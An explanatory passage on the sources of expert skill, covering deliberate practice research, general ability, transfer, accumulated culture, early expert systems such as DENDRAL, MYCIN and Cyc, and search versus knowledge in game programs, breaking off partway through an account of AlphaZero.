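Ericsson and Harwell (2019) object in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that much of what Macnamara and her colleagues counted was not deliberate practice. It included nursing students' hours in lectures, team training and, in one study, hours athletes spent watching their sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell kept only results where the performance was reproducibly superior, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people practiced alone or under individual supervision. Fourteen results remained, none from the professions. The average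 correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, so practice accounted for 29% of the variance.

They then corrected for errors of measurement. People remember their hours badly, and a few rounds of golf are an imperfect measure of a golfer. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation, and the standard correction is:

corrected share = observed share / (reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

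A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. Dividing 0.292 by the product of the two, 0.48, gives about 61%.

Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. With 0.8 for both measures, the share falls to 46%. Some evidence does support assuming a lower reliability. Musicians' estimates of their weekly practice correlated at 0.74 with their diaries, and chess players' estimates at only 0.60. Studies also often ask about practice from decades ago. A bigger problem is that the correction assumes random errors. If better players tend to exaggerate their hours, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further.

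The disagreement therefore depends on which activities count as practice and how badly people remember them, and the two matter about equally. Stricter criteria double the share from 14% to 29%, and correcting for faulty recall doubles it again. The same correction would raise the original 14% to about 30%.

The stricter definition also has problems. Ericsson rejected several studies that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. The definition also gives the teacher a central role, but among the 14 results, practice correlated with performance at 0.56 with a coach and 0.51 without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

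Hours are also a poor measure of what people have learned. Members of a chess club in Buenos Aires needed from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some players spent long periods playing socially rather than trying to improve. They also describe a study in which older expert pianists had practiced for an average of 57,739 hours and younger ones for 17,927, yet the older pianists played no better. So neither side's percentage measures what stored knowledge contributes. Someone who learns twice as fast can store the same knowledge in half the time. That difference would lower the percentage credited to practice, even though both people owe their skill to what they know.

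### General ability and chess skill

General ability may explain some of the differences that practice does not. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, which accounted for about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlation was 0.32 in samples of young players and 0.11 in adults.

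Chess skill had a similar correlation, 0.22, with crystallized intelligence, but it was no longer significant after Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) corrected a statistical error. Tests of crystallized intelligence cover things like vocabulary and general information, so this result does not show how much chess knowledge matters.

The correlation was weaker among adults than among young players, but it's hard to say whether age, skill level or the measure of skill explains this, because all three differed between the groups. All the adults were ranked players with ratings, while most of the young players were unranked and took a chess test instead. The difference is consistent with reasoning helping beginners and chess knowledge taking over later, which is close to what Ericsson argued.

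*Restriction of range*, the weakening of a correlation when the people in a sample differ little, may also have contributed. Height helps a lot in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The ranked chess players' ratings had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The usual correction for this raises the correlation between fluid reasoning and skill in ranked players from 0.14 to about 0.19. That is still well below the 0.32 for unranked players, so the narrow spread of ratings probably explains only part of the gap.

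Research on practice has the same problem. In a later meta-analysis of sports, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice accounted for only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell reply that we should expect this when everyone in the sample is very good.

At the very top, practice may even point the other way. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. Compared with people just below them, world-class adults had done less practice in their own discipline, had practiced more in other disciplines when young, and had improved more slowly at first. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90% different people. (An overlap of about 10% is still far more than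 chance would produce among the many thousands who play.)

Trying several disciplines may help people find one that suits them, or make them better at learning. But a preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, warns that researchers who study elite performers have selected them for the success they want to explain. Suppose a national squad admits every former youth star and anyone else who is outstanding now. The players who weren't youth stars are all outstanding, but some of the former youth stars no longer are. Within the squad, early success would be correlated with worse current performance, even if it had never harmed anyone's development.

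### How general ability may work through knowledge

In Cattell's theory, people use fluid ability (reasoning) to build crystallized ability (acquired knowledge and skills), so a quick learner's early advantage may later take the form of greater knowledge. A weak correlation between reasoning and adult skill therefore doesn't show that reasoning contributed little.

*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviewed research on games, medicine, aviation and ordinary jobs. Specialized knowledge and skill generally accounted for more of the differences in performance than general ability did in studies that measured both. In one study of 155 students with varying poker experience, knowledge of the game accounted for about 36% of the variance in poker skills. Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, accounted for another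 7%.

But that 7% is only what working memory added after the researchers controlled for knowledge. If a good working memory had also helped the students learn poker, that help would count as an effect of knowledge. In 1986 Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge found a correlation of 0.46 between soldiers' general ability and their job knowledge. They concluded that ability improved the soldiers' work mainly by helping them learn more about it. Correlations can't prove that ability came first, but if their conclusion is right, comparing people with equal knowledge hides most of the effect of ability.

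If ability only speeds up learning, its effect over a career should depend on how much there is to learn. Suppose a job involves 500 procedures, and one worker masters ten a week while another masters five. After 50 weeks the fast learner knows them all and is 250 ahead. After 100 weeks both know all 500. In a job with no limit on what is worth knowing, the gap would keep growing.

Hambrick and colleagues analyzed military data on 10,088 people in 31 jobs. The correlation between ability and hands-on performance fell from 0.34 in the first year of service to 0.21 in the second, and was still 0.22 among people with more than three years of service. An earlier analysis of the same project found that the performance gap between high and low scorers shrank by almost half after the first year but then persisted. Slower learners seem to catch up only partway. Either these jobs keep offering more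 to learn, or ability also helps directly when something unfamiliar comes up. The ability test can't separate these explanations, and it isn't a pure measure of reasoning, since it includes vocabulary and mathematics.

In some tasks, knowledge seems to make general ability less necessary. When 67 people mapped the bedrock of an area from visible rocks, those with better spatial ability made more accurate maps, but only if they knew relatively little geology. This pattern may be unusual. Of the 15 studies in the review that could have shown it, three did, ten did not and two were unclear, though many had too few participants to detect it reliably.

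### Why training one skill rarely improves another

If general ability speeds up learning in every field, raising it would be more valuable than teaching any single subject. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, in which a skill carries over to a closely related task, from *far transfer*, in which it carries over to a loosely related one. Someone who can drive one car can usually drive another, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

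Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. To find out whether activities like chess make people smarter, Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments in which children took chess or music lessons or trained their working memory. Some experiments compared these children with a passive control group, which did no special activity, and others with an active control group, which did a different new activity. An active group is the better comparison, because the excitement of a new activity or the expectation of improving may itself raise children's test scores.

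| Gain on other cognitive and academic skills, in standard deviations | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory training | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Only one chess experiment had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations. Memory training improved children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against active controls, but helped them little on other kinds of tasks.

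We would expect this if people gain mostly specific knowledge from practice. A player who has learned thousands of chess positions can use little of that knowledge in algebra. But general ability may still matter. Sala and Gobet think that smarter people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, which would explain why chess players score higher.

Some kinds of teaching may still raise general ability. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of schooling raised intelligence test scores by roughly one to five points. School lasts much longer than a course of chess lessons and covers far more. It may also teach knowledge and habits that help directly on the tests, so it's unclear how much of the gain is better reasoning.

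### When experience makes people better

Practice can build useful knowledge only if there is something to learn and people can find out when they are wrong. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed poorly. Experts tended to do well when they repeatedly faced similar, fairly predictable problems and got feedback on their decisions, and worse when they had to predict human behavior.

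Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, expected to disagree about expert intuition. In 2009 they published a joint paper that set out two conditions for trusting it. The environment must have stable regularities that let the expert predict what will happen from what they can see, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the fire is going out, but someone who forecasts politics decades ahead may have neither regularities to learn nor timely feedback.

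People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. Each new case would have strengthened his confidence in his predictions.

These conditions may help explain why practice accounted for only 1% of the variance in professional performance, although poor measures of practice and performance are another possible reason. Chess meets both conditions almost perfectly, since its rules never change and every game has a clear result. Research on chess masters is therefore likely to overstate how much experience helps in many other fields.

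### Knowledge accumulated over generations

A community can sometimes learn what none of its members could learn from experience. Bitter manioc, a staple root crop in the Amazon, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Boiling it removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who live on boiled manioc can still poison themselves over many years. The Tukanoan people of Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Someone who skipped the later steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong for years, so she would conclude from her own experience that the steps were useless.

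In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their power mainly to knowledge accumulated over generations, and much less to the intelligence of individuals. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment published in 2007 by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. The comparison is imperfect because the apes had to learn from members of another species, and a two-year-old's reasoning still has a long way to develop. But testing older children would make it harder to separate reasoning from culture, because they have had more time to learn from others.

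One objection to explaining human ability by accumulated knowledge is that only human brains could accumulate it. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never learned to speak. Chimpanzees have trouble producing speech sounds, so later researchers taught them signs instead. Some learned a hundred or more signs but showed little or no grammar.

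Much of human ability requires both a human brain and inherited knowledge, since humans without culture and apes surrounded by it both lack most of what people can do. Which one explains a difference in ability depends on who is being compared. People today can do far more than people 50,000 years ago, mostly because of accumulated knowledge, since brains then were much like ours. The chimpanzee Gua and the Kelloggs' son grew up in the same home, so the difference between them came mainly from their biology. Henrich adds that culture helped shape the brain, because once there was useful knowledge to inherit, evolution favored brains that could learn more from others.

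The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the step from apes to humans in a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI might advance. Ngo had once found the rapid rise of humans a fairly convincing reason to expect AI to rise quickly too. He changed his mind after looking at the details. He now thought a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human rise and would not occur in AI training. He argued that culture made such a sudden difference because humans had no other intelligent species to learn it from, and that they would have developed more gradually if there had been one.

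Yudkowsky accepted that communication or culture had been a threshold in human history, but he expected AI to have thresholds of its own. He also thought AI had an advantage over humans, because developers could plausibly keep running more of an AI system, while human brains can't be enlarged at will or joined together.

He thought that science appeared when humans were only just capable of it, with a few unusually smart people leading the way. If the population had consisted only of its least intelligent tenth, humanity might have taken a very long time to invent science, or might never have invented it. If he was right, differences in ability within one species could determine whether a body of knowledge comes into existence, even though nearly everyone who later uses it learns it from others.

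Yudkowsky also imagined a superintelligence loading chimpanzees with specialized knowledge that they weren't intelligent enough to learn. We can't tell from real apes how capable such an animal would be, because they fail to acquire most human knowledge. Their limits are good evidence that accumulating knowledge takes a certain kind of brain, but weak evidence about how much reasoning a mind would need if it were given the knowledge.

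## What expert systems showed about knowledge written by hand

From the mid-1960s, AI researchers questioned human experts, wrote down what the experts knew as explicit rules, and gave the rules to programs that reasoned in very simple ways. These programs became known as *expert systems*. A few years earlier, another group had tried nearly the opposite, a general method of reasoning that used little knowledge of any subject.

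### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began building the General Problem Solver (GPS). They had studied people thinking aloud about logic problems, and noticed that people often chose a step because it would reduce the difference between what they had and what they wanted. GPS used the same strategy, called *means-ends analysis*.

*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates means-ends analysis with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The biggest difference between the traveler's situation and her goal is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, so she chooses to fly. She can't board a plane yet because she isn't at the airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket become new problems, which she solves in the same way.

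One of the examples in Newell (1963), *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, is a small logic puzzle. GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It had a table listing which rules of logic reduce which kinds of difference. In outline, the solution goes like this:

1. R comes first in the starting statement and last in the goal. A rule for swapping the two halves of an "and" statement gives "if not P then Q, and R".
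2. The first half now contains "if … then" where the goal has "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "P or Q, and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives "Q or P, and R", which is the goal.

Without the table, the program would have had to try rules blindly. If ten rules could apply at every step, there would be 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10 billion sequences of ten.

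But people had to write the table. The general core of GPS took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about any particular subject. Programmers added another 2,100 words for logic and 900 for a river-crossing puzzle, including a list of which differences mattered most. Laird and Rosenbloom count this as a weakness, because much of solving a problem is deciding which actions and aspects of the situation to consider, and a person had already done that before GPS started.

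The river-crossing puzzle also shows how means-ends analysis can mislead. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In every solution, two people must at some point row back together, which undoes the whole gain of the previous crossing. A program that measured progress only by the number of people across would avoid that step.

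GPS solved a variety of puzzles like these. A chemist's or doctor's problem involves far more possible steps, and nobody had written down which steps help in which situation. GPS also tended to follow one line of attack deeper without regard to the larger problem. Partly out of frustration with this, Newell and Simon began to write knowledge as separate if–then rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. Newell lectured on the idea at Stanford in 1967. Two computer scientists in the audience, Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan, decided to use such rules in a program they were already building for chemists.

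### DENDRAL and the shrinking list of molecules

Feigenbaum and Buchanan developed the program DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi to work out how the atoms in a molecule are connected. A chemist may know that each molecule in a sample has 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, but those atoms can be connected in millions of ways. To narrow down the possibilities, the chemist puts the sample in a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules apart and records the masses of the fragments.

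DENDRAL used a method called *generate and test*. It first applied rules to the measurements to infer which groups of atoms the molecule must contain and which it can't. It then generated every structure that met these constraints. Finally, it predicted the measurements each candidate should produce, compared them with the real ones, and ranked the candidates by how well they matched.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) reports that the number of candidate structures for C₂₀H₄₃N fell as the program used more information.

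| Information used | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The DENDRAL team learned enough from talking to chemists to cut the search by a factor of 43 million. This left only one candidate, so the program's search method hardly mattered. Lenat and Feigenbaum note that a blind search could have been sped up by the same factor with 43 million processors.

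These numbers are good evidence for the value of knowledge because the program stayed the same while the knowledge grew. But the last step, which removed more than a million candidates, also used a new measurement of the sample. General chemistry alone could not have identified the molecule, since over a million structures were chemically possible. Narrowing them down required both the rules and the data, so the table doesn't show how much of the reduction came from knowledge alone.

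### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. It held several hundred rules. Three simplified rules in its style are enough to show how it worked:

1. If the patient's white blood cell count is below 2,500, the patient's defenses are weak.
2. If the bacterium came from the blood, is rod-shaped and is gram-negative (a standard staining test), and the patient's defenses are weak, it is probably *Pseudomonas*, with certainty 0.6.
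3. If the bacterium is probably *Pseudomonas*, consider the antibiotic gentamicin.

The program starts from the question of which drug to give and works backward, a procedure called *backward chaining*. Rule 3 could answer the question, but only if the bacterium is known. Rule 2 could identify the bacterium, but it has four conditions. The program asks the doctor about the first three. The fourth is the conclusion of rule 1, which depends on the white cell count, so the program asks for that too. If the doctor enters 1,800, rule 1 applies, then rule 2, then rule 3, and the program suggests gentamicin. If the doctor asks why it needs the white cell count, the program can answer by displaying the rules it is working on.

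Doctors are often unsure of what they see, and the instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* tell them how to qualify an answer. Suppose a doctor is only 0.8 certain that the bacterium is rod-shaped, and this is the weakest condition in a rule that supports *Pseudomonas* with certainty 0.6. MYCIN multiplied the two certainties to get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second rule supporting *Pseudomonas* with certainty 0.5 would close half of the remaining gap to 1, for a total of 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. This arithmetic is crude because it can count the same evidence twice when two rules rely on it.

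MYCIN still gave good advice. In Yu, Fagan and colleagues' *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), MYCIN and nine human prescribers each chose drugs for ten patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods had selected the cases. Eight specialists judged the choices without knowing who had made them or that a computer was involved, and rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable. The five prescribers who were infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

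Each prescriber received 80 ratings (eight judges and ten cases), and MYCIN got 52 favorable ones, two more than the best faculty member. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. All the prescribers scored low, which also shows how much experts disagree about treatment. MYCIN worked from cases that people had already written up, while a doctor at the bedside must first notice which facts matter.

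### The knowledge principle and its critics

Lenat and Feigenbaum generalized from such programs to their *knowledge principle*, which is that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They said explicitly that the reasoning in MYCIN was simple, as it was in R1, a program that the computer maker DEC had used since 1981 to choose compatible parts for customers' orders. By their count, engineers and scientists had built thousands of expert systems in the previous decade, in fields from geology to finance, and nearly all combined weak reasoning with a lot of knowledge.

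They also proposed how performance grows with knowledge. A program first needs enough knowledge to state the problem. After that, each added piece improves performance more than the last until the program is about as good as an ordinary practitioner. Further additions then help less and less because they cover only rare cases. For many useful tasks, they thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to reach that level, and that as many again would take the program much of the way to full expertise.

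These numbers are tiny compared with the tens of thousands of patterns a chess master probably knows. One rule may be equivalent to many patterns, but the comparison also suggests that expert systems succeeded at tasks narrow enough to need few rules.

The principle is hard to test, because Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods and rules of thumb as knowledge along with facts. They also proposed that strategies for controlling reasoning are knowledge, and that intelligence needs no undiscovered reasoning mechanism. On that definition, almost any improvement in reasoning would count as added knowledge. The word "specific" makes the principle easier to test. Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed that only a small part of what an expert knows would remain powerful if it were made general enough to use in other fields. A general method that performed well in many fields with little knowledge of each would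 show that claim to be wrong.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Newell disputed how far expert systems had stopped relying on search. He observed that search kept turning up in them, and that where it didn't, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He also distinguished searching for a solution from searching memory for knowledge that might guide it. A program with ten rules can check them all, but a program with ten million needs a way to find the few that are relevant. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they were putting this problem off until they had a very large program to study it in.

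John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that everyone had always accepted the need for knowledge of the subject, so the principle had to mean something stronger. He also doubted that people could just keep adding rules. MYCIN, for example, could not represent events unfolding over time and did not include the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy guessed that its rules could be saved, but only by moving them onto a new foundation.

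The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1991 that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from a broad intuition to detailed engineering, skipping the hard questions about what makes a stored symbol mean anything. A doctor's idea of a fever is tied to patients she has touched and treated, while MYCIN's symbol for fever was connected only to other symbols. This objection is more serious for a program meant to understand the world in general than for one that recommends drugs, because the doctor using MYCIN connects its symbols to the patient.

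### Why the rules ran out

Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that expert systems were *brittle*, meaning that they performed well inside their field but failed badly just outside it. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people realize that it can still work on large parts but small ones might fall through. A scheduling program would treat the machine as before, because its programmers had included only what the schedule required about plates and holes.

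Each expert system simplified things like time and belief in its own way. This made each program efficient but hard to combine with others, so expert systems couldn't grow into something more general just by being joined together.

Getting knowledge out of experts was slow, a problem that became known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. In *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (Computer History Museum, 2018), Feigenbaum recalled a system for lung diseases whose rules, about 400 of them, came from roughly 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation of the diagnosis. He compared such knowledge to a gold bar, and the labeled examples that modern programs learn from to gold dust, of which one needs 100,000 grains. Reid Smith, who had built expert systems for an oil services company, said that he never had nearly enough labeled examples. At the time, writing rules by hand was often the only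 practical choice.

In the 1970s, Newell's group tried to get around the bottleneck by building a system with tens of thousands of rules that people would teach through instructions, without ever writing individual rules. None of their programs could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure", although R1 grew out of it.

Experts also have skills they can't put into words. Denny Brown, another participant in the 2018 meeting, gave the example of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. They can't say what they look for, so a beginner learns by guessing while an expert says "right" or "wrong". An interviewer who asked such an expert for rules would get either no rules or rules the expert doesn't use. Chess masters may also be unable to describe the patterns they use, since Chase and Simon had to infer them from the way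 players rebuilt positions.

Rules also needed constant upkeep. R1 grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to revise about half of them every year as DEC changed its products. Each change could interact with rules that someone else had written for another purpose. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw that nobody can predict how later additions will use the knowledge already in a system.

Expert systems were still useful. Smith, who had spent 30 years on the program committee of a conference on applied AI, said that people had gradually stopped writing papers about expert systems for the conference because everyone was already using them. The approach stopped making progress toward general intelligence, but much of it survived as ordinary software.

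### Cyc and the bet on broad knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to overcome brittleness by adding more knowledge. Under their *breadth hypothesis*, an intelligent system in an unexpected situation must fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies to distant fields. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use what she knows about electronics, then about electrical devices (turn it off and on), then about machines in general (hit it).

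Much of Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence came from language. In "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen", a reader has to know about boxes, ink and pens to tell which kind of pen is meant. These examples show that understanding takes broad knowledge, but not that adding this knowledge by hand would produce understanding. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less hard evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the knowledge principle.

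Lenat's earlier programs had also led him to favor broad knowledge. AM, from the 1970s, started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprising results before it stalled. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields before it stalled too. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge to keep making discoveries.

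AM may also have stalled because it reached mathematical ideas that Lisp, its programming language, expressed less neatly than its earlier ones. Lenat and John Seely Brown had argued in 1983 that AM did well partly because small changes to Lisp code often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. If this is why AM stalled, more facts about the everyday world might not have helped.

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to build the broad knowledge base he thought AI needed. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author assumed readers already knew. If an article mentioned that a furnace uses up coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, and then the more general rule that products are worth more than the materials used to make them.

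Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to enter nearly a million *frames*, each describing one concept, in about ten years. They estimated that this would take 200 person-years and cost $50 million. Each person would have to enter about 5,000 frames a year, or about 20 per working day. Their three estimates of the number of frames needed to cover the full range of human knowledge were all close to a million. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another assumed that people store four new items an hour from birth to adulthood. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had measured how many frames an article needs or how many items people store in an hour.

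Lenat planned to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand only until it knew enough to learn faster by reading. He thought a system learns faster the more it already knows, since it can connect new information to old. Once Cyc had caught up with human knowledge, he expected it to make discoveries by experiment. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed about a decade for writing by hand and another for reading.

Whether the plan could work depended on how strongly learning speeds up with knowledge. Suppose 20 people enter 100,000 frames a year, and each year reading adds a fixed share of what the system already holds. If the share is 10%, reading matches the team's pace at one million frames, which fits the plan. If it is 0.1%, reading matches that pace only at 100 million frames, which would take the team about a thousand years to write. Nobody knew the share, and Lenat and Feigenbaum said the only way to find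 out was to build the system.

Lenat's team kept building Cyc for almost 40 years, from 1994 as the company Cycorp. By estimates made after his death in 2023, Cyc held about 30 million facts and rules and had taken roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. The 30 million isn't directly comparable with the planned million frames, because a frame can hold many facts. Cycorp sold applications to businesses and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to learn mostly by itself. Lenat had known he was gambling, and argued in the profile *Doug Lenat: A Twenty Year Bet* that anyone with even a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

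People have drawn different lessons from Cyc. The economist Robin Hanson used it in a debate about how fast AI would advance. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation eventually work better. Cyc is evidence against writing down common sense by hand, since ten times the planned labor did not produce the promised acceleration in learning.

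Cyc's record is much weaker evidence against the knowledge principle than against writing knowledge by hand. A program may need an enormous amount of knowledge that people can't supply by typing in sentences, because typing is slow and people never put much of what they know into words. Language models later learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing rules for them, and they are far less brittle than expert systems were. This fits the view that Lenat was right that programs need broad knowledge but wrong about how to get it. But language models also represent knowledge and reason with it differently from Cyc, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from writing knowledge by hand.

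The evidence from narrow fields has a similar gap. DENDRAL and MYCIN had weaker reasoning than GPS but much more knowledge, and they did work that GPS could not have done without a large body of added knowledge. But nobody gave MYCIN's rules to a much better reasoner to see how far it would surpass the specialists. GPS also wasn't the best that reasoning could do, since it ran on machines with about 32,000 words of memory. By the mid-1970s, chess programs were examining about a million positions per move, and Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that a fast enough program might beat every human at chess without relying on their principle.

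## How search and learned knowledge trade off in game-playing programs

Programmers have often tested the effects of search and knowledge separately in game-playing programs. They can keep a program's knowledge the same and let it search ten times as many positions, or keep the search the same and improve the knowledge. They can then play a few hundred games to estimate how many rating points the change added. Nobody ran the equivalent experiment on MYCIN by giving its rules to a better reasoner.

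### Searching a small tree

Most game-playing programs combine search with an *evaluation function*, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Suppose a program can choose between moves A, B and C, and its opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function estimates the program's chance of winning after each reply.

| Move | After first reply | After second reply | Value of the move |
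|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 20% |

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the program, so each move is worth the lower of its two numbers, and the program plays B. In deeper trees, this procedure, called *minimax*, starts from the last positions and works back, taking the lowest value wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the program moves.

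The program can also skip part of the tree. If it has already valued B at 55% and then finds a reply to C that leaves it with 20%, it can reject C without examining the other reply. *Alpha-beta search* uses this shortcut throughout the tree, and it saves the most work when the program examines good moves first. With 30 moves per turn, there are 810,000 positions four half-moves ahead. A program that always tried the best move first would need to evaluate only 1,799 of them. Knowing which moves are probably good therefore greatly reduces the amount of search needed, as it seems to for human masters.

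Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) describe two extremes in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*. A program with a perfect evaluation function would only need to score the positions right after each possible move. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would need no evaluation function, because the rules determine who has won. Neither extreme is practical in an interesting game, so real programs combine search and knowledge.

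The checkers program Chinook reached both limits, complete search and perfect knowledge, in one part of its game. It stored the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion in all, which exhaustive computation had produced in advance. When Chinook's search reached one of these positions during a game, it could use the stored result and search no further.

### Why deeper search helps less and less

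Junghanns and Schaeffer proposed a new curve for the trade-off between search and knowledge. They supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a measure they called the "noisy oracle" (an oracle is a source of correct answers, and noise makes some of them wrong). The curve seemed to conflict with earlier chess results, in which programs had appeared to gain the same amount of playing strength from every extra half-move of search.

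In those earlier experiments, a chess program that searched one half-move deeper than its opponent scored about 80% of the points, or roughly 240 Elo points. In Othello and checkers, by contrast, each extra half-move had helped less than the one before. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) found that the gains shrink in chess too. Match results had hidden the effect because programs searching up to nine half-moves ahead still made so many errors.

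A simple model shows how frequent errors could hide diminishing returns from deeper search. Suppose that whoever makes the last serious error loses, and that a game without serious errors is a draw. If one program averages four such errors per game and a deeper-searching one averages two, the deeper one scores about 67%. If two better programs average 0.2 and 0.1, the deeper one still makes half as many errors, but it scores only about 54% because about 74% of games contain no serious error and are drawn.

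Each extra half-move of search depth also multiplies the computation required, so even a constant gain per half-move would mean a shrinking gain per unit of computation.

Better knowledge can replace some of this search. Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (2000) describes how his Othello program, Logistello, evaluated a position by adding up values for patterns of discs. For example, the eight squares along one edge can be arranged in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, and the program looked up a value for the current arrangement. Buro chose the shapes of the patterns, but a statistical method set about 1.2 million values using several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Compared with the cruder method it replaced, this improved play about as much as searching two half-moves deeper or using a computer ten times as fast.

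In August 1997, the Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 on an ordinary PC, examining 160,000 positions a second. Three months earlier, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess by 3.5 to 2.5, examining 200 million positions a second. Buro estimates that Kasparov examined one or two. Kasparov lost by only one point, so his knowledge, including of which positions to examine, made up for nearly all of a hundred-million-fold disadvantage in search.

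### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero turn search into knowledge

Go was much harder for programs than chess, because it offers far more moves per turn and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to evaluate positions instead. It first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with random weights and used no human games.

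AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each legal move, and the *value* predicts the result of the game. An invented position with three legal moves shows how the program uses and improves them:

1. The policy gives 60% to move A, 30% to B and 10% to C.
2. The program searches from this position. It spends more of its search on moves that the policy favors, and on moves that have led to positions with a high value.
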